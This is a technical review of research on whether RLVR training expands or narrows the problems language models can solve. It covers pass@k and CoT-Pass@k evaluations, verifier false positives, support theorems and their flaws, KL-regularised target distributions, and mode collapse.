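They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reinforcement-learning version. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up and sometimes moved ahead, as in Yue and colleagues' study. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. In one published example, about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumes the rhombus is a square and still gets the correct answer, 480.

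The lead did not hold for every benchmark or model. It was smaller on MATH500 and AMC 2023 than on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 questions each. There was no improvement on Minerva, which includes physics problems and free-form answers unlike those in DAPO's training data. When Wen and colleagues compared Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with the distilled model it started from, neither was clearly better on AIME at large K, even with the reasoning check.

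The result also depends on a judge that Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo found unreliable in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026). They made altered copies of 720 correct solutions from two Qwen3.5 models. Three judges each assessed every version three times, using a lightly extended form of Wen and colleagues' prompt, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the percentage of solutions each judge accepted.

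| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle, final answer correct | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Final answer wrong, reasoning unchanged | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer substituted throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle had no measurable effect on any judge, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. Repeating the verdict three times offers limited protection, because verdicts from one model on one text are likely to share their errors. If the errors were independent, a judge that wrongly accepted 30 percent of flawed solutions would accept the same flawed solution three times in a row only 2.7 percent of the time.

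Even so, the audit does not reverse the AIME result. A lenient judge would also approve the base model's lucky guesses, which would reduce the trained model's lead. The judge could create a false lead only by rejecting sound reasoning from the base model more often than from the trained one. The altered-solution experiment did not test whether this happened, because it did not include the models that Wen and colleagues compared.

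The reasoning check also matters more for some models than for others. For Qwen2.5 models, Taşaltı and colleagues' main judge approved 61.6 percent of the responses with correct answers, and the average difference between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points. For the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, it approved 94.8 percent, and the average difference was 4.1 points. Much of the evidence for shrinkage comes from Qwen2.5 models, where guesses may affect the results more.

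Human checks have found sound reasoning behind most of the rare successes, though the samples are small. Yue and colleagues took GSM8K questions that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts and read the responses that reached the correct answer. The base model had at least one response with sound reasoning for 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25.

One check on AIME 2024 removed questions that the base model occasionally answered correctly without writing any reasoning. The pass@k curves kept a similar shape on the remaining 18. Among the hardest questions each model answered correctly, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

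Correct guesses become a larger problem as the number of samples grows. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) increased the number of responses per AIME 2025 question from 1,024 to 13,312 for Qwen3-4B. The model answered some additional questions correctly, but GPT-5 checked its reasoning against human-written solutions and rated it invalid in those cases. Counts of solved mathematics problems are therefore less reliable when they are based on thousands of samples than on a few hundred.

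However, scattered numerical guesses are a poor explanation for losses on problems that the base model solved fairly often. In Yang's example, the base model solved a problem in 14 of 128 attempts, and ProRL solved it in none.

### Errors in unit tests

Guessing is less of a problem in programming because a program must pass every unit test. On the three sets of programming questions that Wu and colleagues used, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 16 questions and lost 37, a split that would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Shrinkage in the smallest models therefore also occurs on questions whose answers are hard to guess.

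The programming results for 7-billion-parameter models are less clear. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had higher pass@K than its base model on most of six LiveCodeBench versions, with up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues compared the same pair with 2,048 attempts and found the trained model slightly behind on versions 5 and 6. Across Wu and colleagues' three programming sets, the trained model solved seven questions that the base model did not and failed nine that the base model solved, which is consistent with no change.

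Unit tests also accept some wrong programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that drawing more samples cannot lower a checker's false-acceptance rate, which limits how accurate repeated sampling can be. If a checker wrongly accepts one in 10,000 responses to a question the model cannot solve, the question has a 2.5 percent chance of being counted as solved after 256 attempts and a 56 percent chance after 8,192.

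These errors would tend to exaggerate the base model's coverage more than the fine-tuned model's. On the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, Stroebl and colleagues found that models with lower single-attempt accuracy produced more false positives. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that correct answers with faulty reasoning became more common on harder benchmarks and persisted as the number of samples grew. Both patterns are relevant because base models have lower single-attempt accuracy and the questions at risk of being lost are mostly hard. This objection weakens the finding, especially when a loss depends on one or two successes in thousands of attempts.

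### Temperature and truncation

Some solutions may be counted as lost because the temperature and top-p settings make them rare or impossible to sample, even though the trained model still gives them some probability.

Changing the temperature has recovered only a little coverage. When Yue and colleagues tested both models at several temperatures, the base model got worse above 1.0, while the trained model was fairly stable. That fits their entropy-matching test, in which a higher temperature did not close the gap.

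*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a trained Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. The model's pass@256 was 58.3, 61.4 and 59.1 percent at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, respectively. A decoding rule that sampled from the base model where it and the trained model agreed, and used the trained model's most probable token where they disagreed, reached 67.5 percent. The trained model's limited coverage may therefore come partly from how it distributes probability where it agrees with the base model.

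Sampling at many temperatures can solve more questions than sampling at one. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe gave Qwen3-4B 1,024 attempts at each of 12 temperatures, plus one attempt at temperature zero. The model solved 73.3 percent of AIME 2025, compared with 60.0 percent at a temperature of 0.6 alone. They argue that different temperatures solve different hard questions, but some of their evidence is weak. One question had two successes in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the true success rates at those temperatures were equal, two successes would both fall in the 0.7 run a quarter of the time.

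They also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version trained by reinforcement learning. When sampled at a single temperature, the base model never fully caught up with Polaris. When sampled across a sweep of temperatures from 0 to 1.4, it matched Polaris, and each model missed three of the 30 questions. This comparison favoured the base model because it had 128 samples at every nonzero temperature, while Polaris had 128 at 1.4 only. A fair test would give both models the same sweep and also vary top-p.

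Wu and colleagues compared the base model and ProRL without sampling from either, by measuring each model's perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the text's tokens. On lost questions, ProRL's perplexity was higher than the base model's in every comparison. For Sonnet's solutions to lost AIME 2024 questions, it was 2.12, compared with 1.70 for the base model. On gained OlympiadBench questions, ProRL's perplexity was lower than the base model's.

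That pattern suggests that some losses reflect changes in the model's own probabilities, but it is only partly specific to lost questions, because ProRL's perplexity was also higher on questions that neither model solved. For Sonnet's solutions to those questions in AIME 2024, it rose from 8.76 to 14.91. The choice of sampler therefore limits the claim to coverage under the stated settings.

### Answer formats and length limits

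Wu and colleagues applied some of their format corrections for the Reasoning Gym puzzles only to the base model, such as converting fractions into a common notation on a dice task. These corrections could produce false gains for ProRL if they were too strict, or false losses if they were too generous. However, the totals for gained and lost questions exclude the puzzles, so the corrections cannot explain the 175 losses.

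Length limits can have a much larger effect. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit for two Qwen3.5 models on English AIME problems from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens, pass@64 rose from 40.0 to 96.7 percent. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. In their entropy experiment on AIME 2024, ProRL's base model averaged 16,363 tokens and ProRL averaged 7,786. The limit therefore probably cut off more of the base model's attempts, which would make the measured losses too small.

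### Ceilings and missing solutions

A net loss can arise simply because there are more solved questions to lose than unsolved ones to gain, as in the ProRL mathematics counts. The 7-billion-parameter base model in Wu and colleagues' study solved every question on AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and one LiveBench reasoning set, so any change there had to be a loss. However, a ceiling does not produce a net loss between two identical models, because their random disagreements are equally likely to go either way.

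ProRL-1.5B-v1 also lost more questions than it gained on harder benchmarks, where that imbalance is reversed. Its base model solved fewer than half of the questions on SimpleQA, the LiveBench language set and both versions of LiveCodeBench, which together left 616 questions to gain and 321 to lose. ProRL gained 16 of the 616 (2.6 percent) and lost 53 of the 321 (16.5 percent). Ceilings cannot account for these losses, although they do weaken conclusions drawn from net counts on easy mathematics benchmarks.

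Question counts also miss the loss of a solution method when the model can still solve the problem another way. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* found such losses on problems that both checkpoints solved. Question counts can therefore understate what training removes, even when every counted success is genuine.

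## Can training reach a solution the base model never produces?

The lost questions would matter less if training also found solutions that the base model could not. Earlier versions of *The Invisible Leash?* included a proof that training cannot find solutions that have zero probability under the base model.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem C.1 in version 4, from February 2026, concerns the exact support of the base model q and the trained model π, counting only correct responses:

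supp(π) ⊆ supp(q)

In words, a correct response that has zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. Wu and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of updates:

1. Before the first update, the two models are identical, so they have the same support.
2. Suppose that a response y* has zero probability after some number of updates. The next update follows the gradient of an average over the model's own responses. The model never samples y*, so y* contributes nothing to the gradient and its probability remains zero.
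3. Repeating step 2 covers any number of updates.

The theorem has no practical consequence for a softmax model, because the model gives every possible output a nonzero probability and so has the same exact support before and after training.

Step 2 also fails for models that have exact zeros. A response that contributes nothing to the gradient can still gain probability, because responses share the network's parameters. Consider a toy model with a single parameter θ and three possible responses. Responses B and C are correct and have probabilities θ/2 and max(0, θ − 0.5). Response A is wrong and has the remaining probability. At θ = 0.4, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Rewarding B raises θ, and at θ = 0.6 the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. C has entered the support even though the model never sampled it. The induction would be valid for a lookup table with a separate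 entry for every response.

Top-p sampling gives the tokens it excludes a probability of exactly zero, but the exclusion isn't permanent. If updates on other responses raise an excluded token's probability under the model enough, the sampler starts to include it.

Because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, training on some problems can substantially change its accuracy on others. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, accuracy on held-out problems more than doubled, although training never sampled a response to any of them.

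Corollary C.2 extends the theorem to pass@k as the number of attempts grows without limit:

lim pass@k(π) ≤ lim pass@k(q)

If a model answers a question correctly with probability s on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. As k grows, this tends to 1 if s is positive and stays at 0 if s is zero. With full support, s is positive for both models on any question that has a finite correct response, so the corollary reduces to 1 ≤ 1. It therefore can't explain why a base model overtakes its trained version at a few hundred attempts.

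### A bound for rare responses

Theorem C.3 replaces zero with a small threshold ε. If a correct response has a probability of at most ε under the base model, its probability after training is at most

ε × exp(2ηTK)

The exponent follows from the softmax formula. Suppose one update changes each token's score by at most η. A token's log-probability is its score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Each term changes by at most η, so the log-probability changes by at most 2η. Over K updates, the log-probability of a response of T tokens therefore changes by at most 2ηTK.

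For ε = 0.0001, the bound exceeds 1 once 2ηTK passes 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. No probability can exceed 1, so beyond that point the bound rules nothing out. The table shows how small η must be to keep the bound below 1.

| Response length (tokens) | Number of updates | Largest change in a score per update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.000046 |
| 8,000 | 300 | 0.0000019 |

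The last row is closest to the response lengths and step counts of the real runs described earlier. η can be larger than the learning rate, which developers often set to around one millionth. The learning rate limits how far each weight moves, but a score depends on many weights, and their small changes can add up.

An earlier version of the paper had a different bound, for a single update:

(1 − γ) e^β (τ + √(2δ)) + γ

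Here τ is the threshold for a rare response, δ is the largest allowed KL divergence from the base model, β is the strength of the reward, and γ is the share of probability given to a separate exploration distribution. Even with γ = 0, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound would allow a response's probability to rise from almost zero to 38 percent in one update. When δ is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1 whatever the other values are.

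Both bounds also apply to individual responses, which are a poor unit for long solutions because any exact wording is very improbable. Under this definition, a model could often solve a question and still have empty empirical support for it, both before and after training.

### How rare solutions can become common

RLVR samples rollouts from the current model, or a very recent version of it, not the original base model. A response that was too rare to appear at the start can therefore appear later if rewards for other responses have made its steps more likely.

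Suppose a model carries out each step of a calculation correctly with probability p, and every step needs the same skill. It then solves an eight-step question with probability p^8. The table gives the chance that at least one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, for questions of different lengths.

| Success rate per step (p) | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78% | 12% | 0.1% |
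| 0.6 | 99.9% | 89% | 24% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At first, the model learns almost entirely from the two- and four-step questions. If this training raises p, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.3 to 0.6, the success rate on eight-step questions rises from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 60, even if no rollout has yet solved one. About a quarter of the groups on eight-step questions then contain a success to reinforce. If every rollout came from the frozen base model, the success rate on these questions in the training data would stay at 1 in 15,000.

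*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process in a small transformer. The model must apply a sequence of operations to a starting state and gets a reward only if the final state is right. It can already perform each operation but has to learn which one to apply next. Beyond a critical sequence length, the initial gradient is exponentially small, so training on long problems alone makes almost no progress.

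When training mixes in shorter problems and each difficulty level is only a modest step beyond the previous one, the shorter problems keep supplying a gradient until the next length becomes learnable. Large gaps instead produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. A model trained to multiply numbers of different lengths showed the same pattern. It progressed steadily with a smooth range of lengths, but with widely spaced lengths it stayed stuck on the harder problems for long periods, sometimes until the end of the run.

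Training on easier questions helps with harder ones only if it teaches something the harder ones require. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports clear improvement on easy subsets of problems but little or none on hard subsets, even when training concentrated on them. Prolonged training did produce some new abilities on hard problems, but the model gradually lost the ability to solve easier ones from MATH-500, so gains in one part of the support can come with losses in another.

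### How the claim changed

The claim was stated most strongly in July 2025. The abstract of *On the Limits of RLVR*, in the version for that month's ICML machine-learning conference, states "We prove that RLVR predominantly preserves the support of the base model" and adds that this inherently restricts the discovery of solutions outside the original distribution. An early version of *The Invisible Leash?* likewise presented the support theorem in its main text.

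In later versions, Wu and colleagues described the work as an empirical investigation and moved the theorems to an appendix, where they remained in February 2026. The abstract limited the claim to "current training conditions", under which RLVR "can operate" as a support-constrained method. The appendix still described RLVR as confined to the base model's initial support unless something else added probability outside it.

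The October 2026 version no longer includes the two support theorems or the accompanying theorem that training lowers entropy. Its new appendix instead contains a proof that an idealised reweighting by reward can bring rare solutions within practical reach. The main conclusion now rests on the counts of gained and lost questions, and the authors say that identifying the causes would require controlled changes to the training recipes.

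*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a training method with guided exploration, still restates the older claim with the same ε for both models and concludes that conventional RLVR is "fundamentally incapable" of expanding empirical support. This conclusion is stronger than Theorem C.3, whose bound grows with training, and it does not hold in general. A correct response with a probability just below ε needs only a small increase to cross it, and Wu and colleagues themselves counted questions that only the trained model solved.

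### When every rollout fails

A practical limit survives the failure of the theorems. *F-GRPO* (2026) treats a group as a set of independent rollouts that each succeed with the same probability. If that probability is s and the group has G rollouts, all of them fail with probability

(1 − s)^G

Every advantage is then zero, so the question gives no direct signal about how to solve it. The table shows how often this happens.

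| Success rate per rollout (s) | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 97.5% |

Training usually returns to a question more than once, which helps with moderately rare solutions. Over ten visits with 16 rollouts each, the chance of at least one success is 80 percent at s = 1 percent, 15 percent at 0.1 percent and 1.6 percent at 0.01 percent. At 0.01 percent, the first success takes about 625 visits on average. These figures assume that s stays fixed, but updates on other questions may raise or lower it. If they lower it, the model becomes less likely to sample the success that could reverse the decline.

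*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes this limit mathematically in a simplified language model where only the final layer learns and each question has exactly one correct response. If the base model gives that response probability α, the paper's version of policy gradient can make it highly likely after a number of reward checks that grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. A response with a probability of 0.0001 therefore needs up to about 100 times as many checks as one with a probability of 0.01.

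When the base model does no better than random guessing, reaching a correct response takes too much computation to be practical, although it is still possible in principle. With k possible tokens at each position and a response of N tokens, a random guess is correct with probability k^−N. Any method that checks only complete responses may need a number of checks that grows exponentially with N to bring the average error below a level set by the base model.

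Checking each token as the model writes it avoids exponential growth in the number of attempts needed. The learner can find the right first token, keep it and move on to the second, so a response with N positions and k options at each takes N × k attempts in the worst case instead of k^N. For 20 positions with 10 options each, that is 200 attempts instead of 10^20. In one synthetic experiment, responses that started with almost no probability stayed that unlikely when only the outcome earned a reward, but became more likely when the reward also covered intermediate steps.

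The exponential scaling is a worst case, so it does not contradict the gradual progress in the transformer analysis. In that analysis, the model could already perform the individual operations, and its training included easier problems. The lower bound also covers problems where neither advantage is available. Evidence from real models is limited, but Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu estimated a success rate of zero for both Qwen3-8B and its base model on the hardest MATH500 questions.

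Even when a group contains a success, the update may not teach the right method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simple model in which wrong steps sometimes lead to a correct answer. If the base model picks the correct step often enough, training makes that step more likely. If it picks the correct step too rarely, training can converge on the wrong steps instead. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) similarly finds that the base model already gave correct solutions a high likelihood on the problems where RLVR improves performance, and a low likelihood on those where performance declines.

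## Would an exact distribution-matching update lose correct solutions?

With 0/1 rewards and a KL penalty, a model that optimised the training objective perfectly would give every correct response at least as much probability as the base model did. The failures just described are therefore not caused by the objective itself. They depend partly on how few correct responses the model samples during training.

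### From a penalised reward to a target distribution

For one question, let q(y) be the base model's probability for response y and π(y) the trained model's. The penalised objective is

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ q)

and the exponential tilt of the base model is

π\*(y) = q(y) · exp(R(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y q(y) · exp(R(y)/λ)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, connects the two by writing out the reverse KL divergence from any distribution π to the tilt:

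KL(π ‖ π\*) = E_π[ log π(y) − log q(y) − R(y)/λ + log Z ]

The first two terms average to KL(π ‖ q), so multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

J(π) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The term λ log Z does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π\* are identical. The tilt is therefore the unique maximiser of J, and any increase in J lowers the reverse KL divergence to the tilt.

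This makes the two halves of the proposed explanation harder to separate. A method that maximises reward with a reverse-KL penalty already matches a distribution. The contrast is clearer for training without a penalty, which has no target distribution.

### Why no correct response loses probability

With 0/1 rewards, exp(R/λ) is e^(1/λ) for every correct response and 1 for every wrong one. If the base model's success probability is s, then Z = 1 − s + s·e^(1/λ), and the tilt multiplies the probability of each correct response by

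e^(1/λ) / (1 − s + s·e^(1/λ))

In their October 2026 version, Wu and colleagues use this factor to prove that exact tilting cannot reduce pass@k. The denominator is a weighted average of 1 and e^(1/λ), so it is at most e^(1/λ), and the factor is at least 1. Every correct response therefore keeps or gains probability, and s cannot fall. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k, it cannot fall either, for any question and any number of attempts.

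The same argument applies to any group of correct responses, such as all those that use a particular method. An exact update would therefore preserve the rarer methods of reaching an answer as well as the answer itself.

Tilting multiplies the odds of success, s/(1 − s), by e^(1/λ) on every question. In the earlier two-question example, training raised the first success probability from 0.3 to 0.9, which multiplies the odds by 21. An exact tilt with the same effect on the first question would raise the second success probability from 0.01 to about 0.175, but in the example it fell to 0.0001.

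The table shows the success rate after an exact tilt.

| Base model's success rate | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 68.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.00027% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At λ = 0.001, the weight in the DeepSeek run, a 0/1 reward would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^1000. Even a question with a base success probability of e^−1000 would reach 50 percent. No real run comes close to this, so with a weak penalty the exact target poorly describes the model that training produces.

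### The base model conditioned on correctness

As λ shrinks towards zero, the tilt approaches a distribution that Dymetman calls the filtered model. It gives each correct response probability q(y)/s and each wrong one probability zero. Running the base model repeatedly and discarding every response that fails the check produces samples from this distribution.

If λ is exactly zero, however, the objective is the expected reward alone. When a question has at least two correct responses, infinitely many distributions then achieve the maximum of 1, and the filtered model is only one of them. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards.

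A positive penalty, however small, breaks the tie. For any distribution that gives only correct responses,

KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ filtered model) + log(1/s)

The second term is fixed, so the filtered model is the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. The February 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash?* calls this limit the "KL-free" case, but without a KL term the objective doesn't favour the closest distribution, and a run could end at any of the infinitely many distributions that maximise reward.

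The preference can also be too weak to matter. The exact maximiser keeps a rare solution, but reverse KL barely penalises a model that drops it.

### Tilting does not always lower entropy

The same February version contains a theorem that tilting always lowers entropy unless the reward is constant. Its proof relies on the identity

H(π) = H(q) − KL(π ‖ q)

which is false in general. Expanding the definition of KL divergence gives

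H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log q(y) − KL(π ‖ q)

The first term averages −log q(y) over the trained model's responses, whereas H(q) averages it over the base model's. The two averages usually differ because training changes which responses are common.

Wu and colleagues give a counterexample to the February identity in the October version. The base model gives a wrong response a probability of 0.9 and a correct one 0.1. If e^(1/λ) = 9, both have a weight of 0.9 before normalisation, so each ends with a probability of 0.5. Entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693. The KL divergence is 0.511, so the identity would give an entropy of 0.325 − 0.511 = −0.186, but the entropy of a discrete distribution cannot be negative.

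The second part of that theorem states that tilting can make rare correct responses less likely and so reduce the total probability of success. This also fails with 0/1 rewards, because tilting raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor. An exact tilt can still reduce entropy, for example when a model that was right half the time becomes right nearly always, but it does not reduce pass@k.

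### How an exact target can still be narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that common settings produce a narrow target, so a model can lose diversity by optimising its objective correctly. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on one or a few of several good outputs. Their analysis compares two responses under the tilt:

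π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [ q(y₁) / q(y₂) ] · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / λ )

Even when rewards differ only slightly, the exponential factor can outweigh the base model's probabilities. If two responses are equally likely under the base model, a reward difference of 0.1 at λ = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely. A difference of 0.01, such as a small bonus for brevity, would still give a ratio of about 22,000.

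Many RLVR runs reward other properties besides correctness. The DeepSeek run also rewarded format, so a correct response in the wrong format received a lower reward than one in the right format. An exact tilt could almost eliminate the badly formatted solution, but it couldn't lower the overall success probability, because no wrong response received a higher reward than a correct one. If some wrong responses scored higher than some correct ones, the success probability could fall.

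When two responses differ in both reward and base probability, λ determines which becomes more common. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two good outputs, one with a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, the other with a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their simulation, the trained model favoured the first at λ = 0.15 and the second at λ = 0.10.

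When two solutions have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the target as in the base model. If one correct solution is 99 times as common as another before training, it is 99 times as common in the target for any value of λ. A weaker penalty raises both probabilities by the same factor.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want all high-reward outputs to have high probability, which is a stricter standard than preserving what the base model could do. If the base model gives its only two correct solutions probabilities of 0.099 and 0.001, the second stays rare under the target, but its probability can rise almost tenfold. The target may disappoint someone who wants varied answers, but it would not reduce the number of questions solved.

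One of their experiments shows a larger loss of correct solutions than the target predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a specified format, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the answers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

The exact target would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless 2 was already very rare, it must have disappeared because of the way training approached the target. The revised conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". Its derivation supports this for unequal rewards and for diversity in the paper's strict sense. For 0/1 rewards, the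 derivation does not explain why a question that the base model could solve becomes harder to solve.

### When the model cannot represent the target

A model may also be unable to represent its target, however long it trains. The filtered model shows why this is demanding. After a given prefix, its probability for the next token v is

q(v | prefix) × s(prefix + v) / s(prefix)

where s(prefix) is the base model's chance of finishing correctly from that point. To match the filtered model, a network must therefore adjust every token by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some token-by-token models and quite simple checkers, no model of the same kind can do this.

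When the model cannot reach the target distribution, reverse KL may favour a poor substitute. Dymetman compares two candidates on a toy problem with three correct responses and two wrong ones. The first keeps nearly the same proportions as the filtered model and is correct 93 percent of the time. The second is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on one response. For any λ below about 0.064, the second scores higher on the objective because its extra 5 points of accuracy outweigh its greater distance from the base model.

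A second toy problem shows what happens during optimisation. A model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a response is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct, and the base model answers correctly about 35 percent of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, so its third token can depend on the second but not the first. It therefore cannot represent the filtered model.

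| Penalty weight (λ) | Most probable responses after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 responses |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The bigram restriction explains only part of this collapse. A bigram model that is always correct can produce at most three of the nine correct responses, because each middle token must determine both its neighbours. For example, it could copy the first token twice, producing only 000, 111 and 222. Dividing probability among those three in the base model's proportions would be as accurate as always writing 000 and closer to the base model, so it has a higher objective value, but the optimiser did not find this solution.

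Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model that could represent the target exactly. When the penalty was weak, training from the base model still collapsed. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse, so the result depended on the training path.

Forward KL avoids this collapse. The bigram model closest to the filtered model in forward KL spreads its probability much more widely, but it is correct only about 39 percent of the time, hardly more often than the base model. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the field's focus on reverse KL. Later sections discuss the alternatives.

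These toy problems concern different solutions to one question. A similar compromise across questions could produce the losses seen in pass@k. Suppose a network cannot improve on both questions in the two-question example, and the change described there is the best available. Expected reward rises by 0.6 on the first question and falls by about 0.01 on the second. At λ = 0.001, the average objective rises by almost 0.3, even though the model is now a hundred times less likely to solve the second question. Nobody has shown that large language models face this exact choice, but the objective would not prevent such a compromise.

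### Where real training departs from the exact update

With 0/1 rewards, then, any genuine shrinkage must come from a difference between actual training and the exact tilt. The simplest difference is that training may omit the KL penalty. Without it, the objective doesn't favour any mixture of correct responses over another, so the learning process determines which mixture the model reaches. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to expected-return maximisation under idealised learning dynamics and describes a KL penalty as a countermeasure that needs careful tuning.

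Even when a recipe includes a penalty, the code may implement something else. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies three common errors:

- Some programs differentiate the sampled log-ratio log(π/q) directly. The gradient of that term averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to one, so the supposed penalty only adds noise.
- Others differentiate log(π/q) + q/π − 1, which gives the gradient of KL(q ‖ π), the opposite direction from the intended one.
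- Programs that add up a separate KL term for each token can ignore how a change in one token alters the text that follows it.

The opposite direction would not in itself remove correct solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the exact solution with a KL(q ‖ π) penalty is

π(y) = λ · q(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. With 0/1 rewards, all correct responses again share one factor, and it is larger than the factor for wrong responses. The average factor under the base model is 1, so the factor for correct responses is at least 1. An exact update with either penalty would therefore preserve them.

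Replacing the reference model during training, as in the DeepSeek run, is also harmless if every update is exact. Two successive tilts at λ = 0.001 are equivalent to one at λ = 0.0005. With inexact updates, however, each new reference carries over any earlier loss of correct solutions.

Finite sampling could also explain the loss of correct solutions. The exact tilt raises the probability of every correct response, including those too rare to appear in any rollout, whereas a real update estimates the change from a small group of rollouts. GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation and clips the probability ratio, and the objective J includes neither operation.

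The proof also applies only to questions where the model reaches the tilt. Most of the measured losses are on benchmark questions outside the training set, where the model's behaviour changes only because it uses the same parameters for every question. A model could match its target on every training question and still get worse on others.

In the proof, "correct" means "accepted by the verifier". The exact tilt multiplies the probability of a response with the right answer but faulty reasoning by the same factor as that of a sound solution. It also lowers the probability of any sound solution that the verifier rejects, perhaps because of an unusual answer format. If a later evaluation accepts that format, the exact update can appear to have lost correct solutions.

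## How can reward-maximising updates strengthen wrong paths and weaken correct ones?

Policy-gradient training can make a wrong path more likely and a correct one less likely, even when it follows the exact gradient with no sampling error. This can happen in a solution with only two steps.

### A tree with two steps

Suppose a model begins its solution with step a or step b, each with probability 0.5. Its second step is correct with probability 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b. A correct second step earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected reward is 0.5.

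The model has separate softmax scores, or logits, for the first step, for the second step after a, and for the second step after b. The gradient of expected reward with respect to one option's logit is

(chance of reaching the choice) × (probability of the option) × (success rate after the option − average success rate at that choice)

| Choice | Option | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
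| First step | a | 1 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) | +0.200 |
| First step | b | 1 × 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) | −0.200 |
| Second step after a | correct | 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) | +0.045 |
| Second step after a | wrong | 0.5 × 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) | −0.045 |
| Second step after b | correct | 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) | +0.045 |
| Second step after b | wrong | 0.5 × 0.9 × (0 − 0.1) | −0.045 |

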